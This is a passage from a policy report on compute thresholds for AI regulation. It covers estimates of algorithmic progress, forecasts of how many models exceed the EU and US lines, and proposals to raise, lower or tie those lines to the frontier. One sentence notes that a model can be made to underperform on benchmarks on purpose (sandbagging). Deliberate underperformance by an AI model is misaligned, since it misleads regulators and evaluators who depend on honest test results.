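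In practice, capabilities spread in a less orderly way. Leading developers keep many of their methods secret, so smaller developers may have to rediscover them, which slows the access effect. OpenAI, for example, published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Where extra performance stops being useful, the leaders lose their advantage and others catch up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognizing handwritten digits, which computers have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

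Publishing a model's weights (its parameters) lets people use the model without training one themselves. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the best downloadable model on its index of cybersecurity skills and matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This lag measures how quickly people get access to a capability, not how much less compute the capability takes.

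### How far the required compute falls

If a capability takes C FLOP today and algorithms become a times as efficient every year, then after t years it takes

C / a^t

Take a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2023. With a threefold improvement each year, the requirement falls by a factor of 27 in three years, to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026. With a tenfold improvement, it falls by a factor of 1,000, to 10^22. At the prices Heim and Koessler used for 2024, those runs would cost about $260,000 and $7,000. (Put the other way round, 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would be worth 2.7 × 10^26 or 10^28 in the *effective compute* of 2023.)

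The formula also shows how long a fixed line keeps covering a new capability. Suppose the capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The required compute falls to the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP after 2.1 years if algorithms improve threefold a year, after one year if they improve tenfold, and after less than seven months if they improve sixtyfold. The American line is already at 10^26, so the next improvement could put the capability below it.

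In the invented curve from the cost-ratio example, the midpoint was 10^27 FLOP, and a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, had about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. After three years of threefold annual improvement, the midpoint is 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and a model trained with the same compute has a 7% chance of being dangerous. At an error-cost ratio of 1/100, the best threshold has fallen from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, while the EU threshold is still 10^25.

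### Measuring the improvement in algorithms

Researchers can't observe *a* directly, so they infer it by comparing models from different years, and their estimates vary widely. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3 to 60 times per year.

#### From image classifiers to language models

An early estimate by Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a reduction of about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the result depends heavily on the chosen target. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so algorithms seem to have contributed little. They might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard target, so algorithms seem to have contributed nearly everything.

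The standard estimate for language models comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They took the scaling law that relates loss to parameters and data, added factors that make both more productive each year, and fitted the resulting formula to hundreds of models. By this estimate, the pre-training compute needed to reach a given loss fell 2.8-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, or 22,000-fold in total.

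The method assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. One of the paper's authors now calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If the developers with the best methods also buy the most compute, the effects of methods and compute are hard to separate statistically. According to the same essay, Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

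Other methods have produced similar figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in 2026, cites a study of open models that removed the effect of falling hardware prices and found about a threefold improvement a year. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed about fourfold in 2025.

#### Measuring capabilities instead of loss

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

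capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

k is the amount of capability that extra compute adds, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. k was estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average estimate was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Matching one year of that improvement through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute.

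The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 3.1 models give a k of only 0.12, which raises the estimate from sixfold to about twentyfold. If extra compute adds less capability, better methods must explain more of the progress. Allowing for this and for statistical error, the researchers get a range of 1 to 50.

They also estimate that, with training compute held fixed, better methods would add about 0.3 units of capability a year, a little over half the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP would therefore be more capable than one trained with the same compute a year earlier, even though the law treats them the same.

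But a regulator worried about models below the line should care more about the progress of the most efficient models than that of the most capable ones, since the efficient models are the first to reach a given capability below the line. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the highest b at each date, their central estimate rose to ninefold a year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty with a ban above 10^24 FLOP, finds an even faster rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It fits a line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and estimates a 16- to 60-fold improvement a year. This includes post-training, which most other estimates largely leave out. According to the Epoch essay, lines of this kind often rest on a handful of models, and some have implied absurd rates such as 30,000-fold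 a year. Developers may also train recent models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

#### Do the gains depend on scale?

All these estimates treat the improvement as the same for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training small language models with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations made little difference, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

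The researchers then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly easy target for loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, the researchers estimated a total improvement of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and a better split of compute between parameters and data together accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the total improvement might have been just 20-fold.

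If this is right, the requirement will eventually fall less than C / a^t predicts. As a capability takes less compute to reach, developers train models for it at a smaller scale, where new methods may help less. Developers far below the line would then gain less from better algorithms than the formula suggests.

Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Compared with an LSTM, the efficiency of modern transformers rises by about 63% a year as training runs grow, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. Rapid progress since 2012 therefore does not guarantee that the compute needed for today's capabilities will fall equally quickly.

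The experiments are weak grounds for reassurance. They used less than 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to the largest models requires an enormous extrapolation. They also didn't test better training data, which, according to the Epoch essay, may be responsible for most of the progress.

#### What the estimates imply

The last column applies each rate to a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023.

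| Estimate | What it measures | Improvement per year | Compute needed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Experiments, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues | Loss, pre-training only | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmarks, most efficient models | 9-fold | 1.4 × 10^22 |
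| Epoch AI essay | Author's best guess, all training | 10-fold | 10^22 |
| MIRI | Most efficient models, all training | 16- to 60-fold | 2.4 × 10^21 to 4.6 × 10^19 |

The highest rate can't have lasted for three years across a broad range of abilities. With 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 100 million parameters on about 77 billion tokens. That model would be roughly the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, and would be very unlikely to match a frontier model from 2023.

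The lowest rates seem to understate progress. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on many standard tests 21 months after GPT-4's release, with about a sixth of the compute. That is a gain in compute efficiency of nearly threefold a year, and it understates the improvement because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model. The Epoch essay compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about the same compute but did much worse on a test of general knowledge, and estimates a two- to fivefold gain a year. The essay's best guess for all training is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Three and ten are therefore reasonable values for planning, though neither is a firm bound.

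A compute threshold is also unlikely to stop algorithms from improving. Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. The estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they probably understate the compute the research used. But the legal thresholds don't restrict small experiments.

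### How many models will be above the line

In 2023, four notable models exceeded 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI's named list had 33. Its researchers thought another 22 were probably below the line but couldn't rule them out. The list is well over a year old, so the number today is almost certainly higher.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the count through 2028. It first estimates how much compute the world will use for AI, then divides it among models of different sizes.

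Kumar and Manning expect total AI compute to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a 3.4-fold forecast, which accounts for more chips, better chips and a rising share of chips used for AI, and the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute between 2017 and 2023. They give the forecast three times as much weight, a choice they describe as subjective. They also assume that 40% of AI compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

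Next, Kumar and Manning assume that the largest training run of each year takes between 5% and 50% of that year's training compute. They divide the rest among models grouped into tenfold bands by training compute, following the pattern of past years. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra, the largest at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, used 90% of the total, and models in the next band down used 8.6%. They then draw models at random from each band until those models have used up the band's compute. They repeat this 1,000 times and count the models above each line.

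| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% range) | Above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Each year, more models cross the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP than the year before, although the total grows by a smaller percentage. The total includes old models, so it overstates the work of a regulator who mainly examines new releases. The median forecast is that about 48 models will cross the threshold in 2028.

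Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the predicted range. However, they had fitted the method to data from the same years, which weakens this support. The year 2024 is a somewhat better test. The method gives 23 models above 10^25 and Epoch found 24, though Kumar and Manning had fixed the size of the largest model at its estimated value. Their assumption that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year has held up well so far. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5-fold a year.

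The forecast covers a different set of models from those the EU will regulate. It includes models that developers never offer in Europe, and it may include video generators that don't count as general-purpose. But it misses many ordinary models because it draws on a database of notable ones. It also leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, although the law may cover some of them.

Epoch's own forecast uses a different method. Epoch projects the size of the largest run from investment, chip prices and training time, and then estimates how many other models will come close to it. It forecasts around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24. By 2030 it forecasts 235, but only 61 if investment levels off and as many as 528 if investors invest heavily in a wide range of developers. The two forecasts agree well for 2026, though this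 is partly because both extrapolate from Epoch's database.

Erben and colleagues are much less certain. They forecast the number of models above 10^25 for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their ranges run from 25 models to 2,007. Epoch had already named more than 25 by mid-2025, so the low end was too low from the start. At the high end, an agency would have to examine more than five models a day for a year. A forecast this wide doesn't help an agency decide how many examiners to hire, but it is a good reason not to treat 77 or 165 as settled.

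### The two yardsticks

The line can seem too low and too high at the same time because people measure its errors against different things. Some use a fixed capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Others use the current frontier, meaning the largest training runs of the time.

| | 2023 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023, at threefold and tenfold improvement a year | 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^23 and 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^22 and 10^20 |
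| The 10^25 line as a share of the largest run | 1/5 | less than 1/100 | less than 1/1,000 |
| Models above the line | 4 | 77 | 165 |
| Of these, models at least ten times smaller than the largest run | 0 | about 53 | about 138 |

The last three rows use observed figures for 2023 and Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the ends of 2026 and 2028. Kumar and Manning expect a few runs above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026 and above 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the largest runs turn out smaller, fewer of the covered models will be far behind the largest. Grok-3, the largest model on Epoch's mid-2025 list, used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

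The line becomes more under-inclusive over time when judged against the fixed capability. In 2023, training a model with that capability took 10^25 FLOP, so the line was in the right place. By 2026, it takes 1/27 to 1/1000 of that compute, depending on how fast methods have improved, so a developer can train a model with the capability and stay well below the line.

Judged by the frontier, the line becomes more over-inclusive. In 2023 all four covered models were within a factor of five of the largest. By the end of 2026, about two-thirds of the covered models will be at least ten times smaller than the largest, and by 2028 more than four-fifths will be. (A line set at a tenth of the largest run would instead catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year, by Kumar and Manning's median forecast.)

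Whether a fixed line misclassifies a model can depend on whether the law targets a particular capability or the frontier. A hypothetical 2026 model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP has the capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023. Leaving it out is an error if the law targets that capability, but correct if the law targets the frontier. A second hypothetical 2026 model, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, is more capable than any model from 2023 but well behind the best of its own year. Covering it is correct if the law targets the capability, but over-inclusive if the law targets the frontier. Growth in the number of covered models is therefore not in itself evidence of over-inclusion, because most of the new ones belong above the line if the capability is truly dangerous.

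The level of capability that counts as dangerous may also change. Erben and colleagues point out that a capability can become less risky as society adapts, for example when other AI models help to defend against it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers could use their most advanced models to find security flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where defence may be much harder than attack. A model that can break into the computer networks of 2023 might therefore be fairly harmless in 2028, while one that can help design a pathogen might still be as dangerous as it was in 2023.

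The direction of the error also depends on how much compute a dangerous capability requires. Suppose a capability that doesn't exist yet would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. The EU's line at 10^25 would then be over-inclusive even by the fixed yardstick, since every model between 10^25 and 10^27 would be harmless. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, the required compute would fall to 10^25 in 4.2 years. With tenfold improvement, it would take two. After that, the law could miss new models below the line that have the capability, while still covering older, less efficiently trained models above the line that lack it.

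## Whether to raise the line, lower it or tie it to the frontier

Regulators who agree that a fixed threshold needs changing may still disagree about which way to move it. They have to lower it as training methods improve if they want to keep covering a given capability, but raise it as training runs grow if they want to keep the number of covered models manageable, and they cannot do both with a single threshold.

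### What should move the line

Of the other developments Heim and Koessler discuss, falling hardware prices are the easiest to misread. Cheaper chips let more developers afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the run produces the same model with the same dangers. Raising the line for this reason saves developers and examiners some work but, as Heim and Koessler point out, exposes society to more risk. This can be worthwhile when examiners are overloaded, but it doesn't show that the newly exempt models are safe.

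Regulators will probably raise the line as they learn more about which models are dangerous. Heim and Koessler expect this because a cautious regulator starts with a low line and relaxes it as the evidence comes in. The invented risk curve from the cost-ratio example supports them. Suppose the error-cost ratio is 1/100 and the regulator thinks the midpoint of the curve is equally likely to be 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP. The best line is then 10^24.7. If the regulator learns that the midpoint is 10^28, the best line rises almost 60-fold, to 10^26.5. If the midpoint is 10^26, the best line falls by only about 40%, to 10^24.5. However, a regulator learns mostly about the models the law covers, so if the line starts too high, the regulator will see little evidence that it should come down.

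Society can also become better or worse at coping with AI. Suppose that algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year. Suppose also that, because of better defences, a model would need *d* times as much compute as a year earlier, with unchanged methods, to pose the same risk. A line that tracks a constant level of risk then has to change each year by a factor of

d / a

If *a* is 3 and defences don't improve, *d* is 1 and the line falls to a third of its previous level. If *d* is also 3, the line can stay where it is, and if *d* is larger, it should rise. Heim and Koessler describe efficiency gains as the upper limit on how fast the line might have to fall, which holds only while *d* is at least 1. If more people want to misuse models, or the institutions that deal with attacks get weaker, *d* drops below 1 and the line has to fall faster than algorithms improve.

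Nobody has measured *d*, and it is presumably higher for cyberattacks than for engineered pathogens.

### Raising the line to 10^26

In their 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They say the current threshold would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that evaluators should concentrate on the few at the frontier. They want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than track a fixed level of capability, because improving algorithms make that harder every year.

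Workload is a strong argument for raising the line. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are right, 77 models will be above the current line of 10^25 by the end of 2026, and 24 of them will be above 10^26. The unit would have about half a person per model at the current line and one and a half at the higher one. The real load is somewhat lighter, but the team would still be too small to test close to 77 models thoroughly.

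Raising the line would therefore greatly reduce over-inclusion if the aim is to watch the frontier, but it would add under-inclusion if the aim is to cover a dangerous capability. New models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, even if better methods had made them highly capable. Erben and colleagues accept this because the Commission can still designate a model below the line, so their recommendation depends on the Commission being willing to use that power.

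Raising the line to 10^26 would also help only briefly. The forecast of 24 models above 10^26 already exceeds the study's target of 10 to 20. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81, slightly more than the number now expected above 10^25, so a tenfold increase would offset about two years of growth. To stay within the target at the end of 2027, the line would have to be near 10^27, above which Kumar and Manning expect 10 models.

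#### The study's scheme for later changes

Erben and colleagues know their threshold will go out of date, and they propose a way to update it. The regulator would decide how many models it can examine and set the threshold to cover roughly that many of the largest. Twice a year it would review how many models the threshold covers, how much more capable recent models have become, and any new evidence on algorithmic efficiency. Training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, so each review would have to allow for the largest runs to double before the next one.

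If evaluations keep finding little risk in the covered models, the regulator should raise the line. It should lower the line only as a last resort, if other legal tools have failed to deal with capabilities that spread to smaller models. A training run typically takes two to six months, so a developer could start a run under one rule and finish it under another. The study therefore also recommends that regulators publish non-binding forecasts of how the line will move.

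The study leans towards giving this job to a permanent body with its own technical staff. Such a body could respond to a breakthrough between reviews and would build expertise that an occasional committee lacks, but developers would have less warning of changes. An emergency procedure combined with a minimum period between ordinary changes, which the study also mentions, seems a reasonable compromise.

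#### How the approach could fail

The study describes two ways its approach could fail. One is that developers stop training bigger base models and instead keep improving old ones with post-training that uses little compute. Capabilities would then rise while compute stayed flat, and even a very low threshold couldn't identify the best models. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025, because training runs were still growing. Post-training would also have to keep using little compute, since the EU counts that compute too. But this can happen to some models without happening across the whole field, as DeepSeek-R1 showed.

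The other danger is that algorithms improve faster than training runs grow. The study assumes they don't, though it notes that the measurements are very uncertain. Later estimates make the assumption look doubtful. The largest runs grow about 4.6-fold a year, whereas efficiency improves sixfold according to the benchmark study by Ho and colleagues, and tenfold according to a guess in the Epoch AI essay.

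This matters because the scheme ranks models by compute. With a tenfold gain, a model trained today with a fifth of the compute used for last year's largest model would outperform that model but rank below it. A regulator looking for the 20 most advanced models would then get a list that included many old models and missed some of the best new ones. The study suggests that the law might then need a lower line, along with a development date to exclude old models.

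### Tying the line to the largest training run

A law could avoid repeated increases by defining the line relative to the frontier. Heim and Koessler give the example of a line one order of magnitude below the largest known training run, as do Erben and colleagues. In the version Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator would look up the largest model so far every three months, and until the next check the law would cover every new model with at least a tenth of that model's compute.

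Their median forecast is that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The 90% ranges start at 6 or 7 models and end at 25 to 35. A tighter rule, limited to models within a factor of about three of the largest, would cover 6 to 8 a year, and a looser one, with a factor of about 32, would cover 20 to 24. None of these numbers shows a rising trend, so it would be much easier to decide how many examiners to hire.

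The lack of a trend follows largely from the way Kumar and Manning built their forecast. A rough calculation shows why. Say the largest run uses a share *s* of the year's training compute, and all the models within a factor of ten of it together use 90%. If their sizes are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the average one is about 0.39 times as big as the largest. The number of models is then

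n ≈ 0.9 / (0.39 × s) ≈ 2.3 / s

The formula no longer includes total compute, so the number of models stays the same however fast the industry grows. It depends on how far one developer dominates. Kumar and Manning assume that *s* is between about 5% and 50%. Their middle value of 16% gives about 15 models, while 5% gives 46 and 50% gives 5.

Past counts varied more than the median forecast does. In the database used for the forecast, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. A regulator with enough staff for 15 models a year would sometimes be short of people, but would not face the steady growth in the number of models that a fixed line brings.

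#### What a moving line lets go

A threshold tied to the frontier controls over-inclusion well, but Erben and colleagues think its most serious weakness is that it may ignore gains in algorithmic efficiency. The threshold rises as training runs grow, while the compute needed for a given capability falls, so the gap between them widens quickly.

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in the largest model in the world, trained with C FLOP. If the largest runs grow *g*-fold a year, the line after *t* years is at (C/10) × g^t, and the compute needed for the capability has fallen to C / a^t. They meet when

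t = ln 10 / ln(a × g)

With *g* at 4.6, this takes ten or eleven months if algorithms improve threefold a year and about seven months if they improve tenfold. After that, a developer can train a new model with the capability and stay below the line. A fixed line starting from the same place would cover such models for 2.1 years in the first case and one year in the second. Tying the line to the frontier therefore ends coverage considerably sooner, just as the capability starts to spread to smaller developers.

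A moving line could also stop covering models it once covered. At 4.6-fold growth, it would pass today's largest model in about 18 months, although that model would be as dangerous as before. The law could prevent this by fixing a model's status at release until the developer shows that the model is safe. But then a model trained 18 months later with the same compute and better methods would have no extra duties, while the older, weaker model still would. That would be hard to justify to the older model's developer.

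#### Disclosure and planning

Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies could influence a frontier-tied line through what they disclose. Suppose the line is set at a tenth of the largest known run, and that run is 10^27 FLOP, so the line is 10^26. If the leading developer announces a run of 5 × 10^27, the line rises to 5 × 10^26, and the developer's own mid-sized models fall below it, as do many of its rivals' models. If the developer would rather keep its rivals under the heavier rules, it can keep the run secret. The law would have to make reporting compulsory and specify whether a model that nobody outside the company can use counts as the largest. Using the trend across several large runs, as the study also suggests, would make it harder for one company to move the line.

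The study's other objection, that a moving line makes planning difficult, is weaker. The line is tied to the largest run so far, which can never shrink, so it can only rise. A developer who plans to stay below the line will therefore stay below it, and one who expects to be above it risks only some unnecessary preparation. A fixed line that officials might lower in the middle of a training run is a greater risk to developers.

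### Lowering the line

A lower line reduces under-inclusion when the law targets a fixed capability. The EU's presumption would have covered DeepSeek-R1 if the line had been 10^24 FLOP. Even that line may now be too high, because with efficiency tripling each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 already takes less than 10^24.

A lower line has the drawback of covering more old models. By the end of 2023, the database that Kumar and Manning used had 4 models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. Moving the line from 10^25 to 10^24 would add 15 models from 2023 or earlier, and moving it to 10^23 would add 50. If the capability did require 10^25 FLOP with the methods of 2023, none of those added models has it, so they would all be false positives.

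A date cut-off would solve this part of the problem. The law could, for example, keep the line at 10^25 for models trained before 2026 and apply 10^24 to later ones. That would exclude older models between the two thresholds while still covering new ones in that range. Erben and colleagues object that date requirements would complicate the rules considerably, but a developer will almost certainly know what year it trained a model.

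A model's date is less clear when a developer trains an old base model further. Adding reasoning training in 2026 to a model from 2023 could make it much more capable, so the cut-off would have to use the date of the latest substantial training. Otherwise developers would have a reason to keep building on old models, which is the study's first failure mode.

A cut-off also doesn't reduce the number of new models. Kumar and Manning's method assigns about a tenth as much total compute to each tenfold step down in model size. The models in each step are also about a tenth as big, so every step contains roughly the same number of them. Lowering the line from 10^25 to 10^24 would add about 15 new models a year, and lowering it further to 10^23 would add another 15. These are minimum figures because the database includes only notable models and, Kumar and Manning warn, misses more of them the further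 they are from the frontier.

Many of the developers newly covered by a lower line would be too small to meet the EU's full set of duties easily. A lower line therefore makes most sense for a light duty such as notification, which would still give the regulator a chance to notice an unusually capable small model.

### Adjusting compute for better methods

One date cut-off would not last, because methods keep improving. At threefold a year, the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold about every two years, so the law would need another lower line and another date each time. Effective compute does the same thing continuously. The law would multiply a model's training compute by an index of algorithmic efficiency for the year of its training:

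effective compute = training compute × index

The index is 1 in the base year and rises as methods improve. It works like the price index economists use to compare wages from different years. With 2023 as the base year, a line at 10^25 FLOP of effective compute would leave out a 2023 model trained with 10^24 FLOP. It would cover a 2026 model trained with the same amount only if the index had risen to at least 10 by then.

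| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Index in 2026 (2023 = 1) | Effective compute of a 2026 model trained with 10^24 FLOP | Position relative to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 9.3 | 9.3 × 10^24 | Just below |
| 3-fold | 27 | 2.7 × 10^25 | Above |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 10^27 | 100 times above |
| 60-fold | 216,000 | 2.2 × 10^29 | More than 20,000 times above |

Researchers have published or proposed rates across this whole range. A developer with a 2026 model of this size couldn't tell whether the law applied until officials picked a rate, and any later correction to the index could change the answer.

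AI researchers don't agree on how to measure a model's performance, whereas economists broadly agree on which goods to include in a price index. Heim and Koessler found no consensus on which measure to use or when in a model's development to apply it, though they hope a basket of benchmarks could one day make effective compute the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. Loss is hard to manipulate but a poor guide to particular dangers. Benchmarks can measure those dangers more directly, but a developer can make a model underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Scores also depend on fine-tuning and on how the tester words the questions.

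A yearly index also makes the same adjustment for better methods to every model from a given year, even though Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varies widely. It would therefore overstate the capabilities of inefficiently trained models and understate those of efficiently trained ones.

The regulator could instead estimate effective compute model by model, by calculating how much compute a standard 2023 training recipe would have needed to reach the model's score. This takes account of each developer's methods, but nobody can do it until the model exists, so the regulator would lose its advance warning. The calculation may also require details that the developer wants to keep secret. Converting the score into FLOP also adds little, so it would be simpler to write the law in terms of the score.

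Companies have better access to the necessary information, and Heim and Koessler note that companies can use effective compute internally, for example to decide when their safety policies require a new check. In 2024, the two recommended against using it for regulation. That advice holds in 2026 because estimates of the yearly gain still differ so widely.

### Who can change the number

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that every compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. The United States lost its strongest such mechanism when President Biden's order, which required regular updates, was revoked. Heim and Koessler thought these updates should involve checking the threshold at least every couple of months.

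California's SB 53 has a slower procedure. Each year, beginning by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it. If the legislature changes the compute threshold, the one in New York's law won't change automatically.

#### The EU's power to amend

The European Commission can make the amendments that Article 51(3) of the AI Act calls for without waiting for a new law. It does so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block but not rewrite.

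The article lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as reasons to change the threshold, but it doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler think the mention of hardware may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper computing doesn't make a model with a given amount of training compute any more dangerous. They also criticise the article for not including better knowledge of risk and changes in society among the reasons.

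They find a clearer answer in the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. It refers to the most advanced models without giving a date, so they read it as meaning the most advanced at any given time. On that reading, the threshold should move with the frontier, and the law supports raising it. Algorithmic improvements would then be a reason to lower it only if they let models trained with less compute reach the frontier.

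#### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. That burden is a reason to avoid over-inclusion, but it isn't evidence that the companies' models are harmless. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who often warns about the dangers of AI, also wanted a revised threshold and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

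By February 2026, the Commission had tentatively listed for that year a delegated act that might revise the threshold, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), which summarised press reports of an internal document. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He called the threshold outdated and its revision an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market while remaining predictable.

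The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the threshold unchanged in July, and enforcement began in August. On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent providers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. No later change to the threshold is publicly known as of early December 2026.

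About 16 months have passed since the Commission was preparing its briefing for the member states, and at 4.6-fold growth a year the largest training runs grow nearly eightfold in that time. Some delay is understandable, since a delegated act takes months and a badly chosen number could soon need correcting. But the twice-yearly reviews that Erben and colleagues recommend would require a much faster procedure.

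The Commission has also postponed work on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, which a higher line would make more important. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the same internal document gave these criteria low priority. The Commission can designate models without more detailed criteria, but developers would have little idea which models below the line it might choose. If it raises the threshold to 10^26 before settling the criteria, it will reduce its workload at once but rely on a power it has barely begun to define to correct the resulting under-inclusion.

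## Adding other tests to reduce both errors

Moving a compute threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Adding a second test, such as one based on a model's capabilities, its training cost or its developer's size, can sometimes reduce both. Whether it does depends on how well the test identifies dangerous models and how the law combines it with the compute threshold.

### Combining two conditions

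A law can cover only models that are above the compute threshold and also meet a second condition. Compared with using the threshold alone, this can only remove models from coverage, so it reduces false positives but may add false negatives. A law can instead cover any model that is above the threshold or meets the second condition. This can only add models, so it reduces false negatives but may add false positives.

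In the invented example of 200 models, 10 are dangerous, and the original line covers 40 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Suppose the regulator also has a capability test that flags 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of harmless ones, whatever their compute. With AND, the law covers only the flagged models above the line. On average, these are 7.2 of the 8 dangerous models there and 6.4 of the 32 harmless ones. With OR, all 40 models stay covered, and the test adds an average of 1.8 of the 2 dangerous models below the line and 31.6 of the 158 harmless ones.

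| Rule | False positives | False negatives | Models to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original line alone | 32 | 2 | 0 |
| Original line AND test | 6.4 | 2.8 | 40 |
| Original line OR test | 63.6 | 0.2 | 160 |
| Test alone | 38 | 1 | 200 |
| Lowered line AND test | 18 | 1 | 100 |

The combination in the last row reduces both errors compared with the original line. Lowering the line to cover 100 models brings in all 10 dangerous ones, and the test then clears most of the harmless ones. However, someone has to test all 100 models.

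The choice between AND and OR depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to burden a harmless one. At the original line, AND spares about 26 harmless models but misses 0.8 more dangerous ones, which helps only if a miss is less than 32 times as bad as burdening a harmless model. OR burdens about 32 more harmless models but catches 1.8 more dangerous ones, which helps if a miss is more than about 18 times as bad. If a miss is 100 times as bad, AND makes the original line worse and OR makes it much better, before counting the cost of the tests.

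These results depend on a good test. If the test flagged only 60% of dangerous models, combining it with the lowered threshold using AND would miss 4 of them, twice as many as the original threshold alone. The test has to flag more than 80% to improve on the original threshold. A poor test does less damage with OR, because it can't exempt a dangerous model that the compute threshold has already caught. A regulator with unproven tests should therefore be more willing to use them to add models than to exempt them.

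### Rebuttal and designation in the EU

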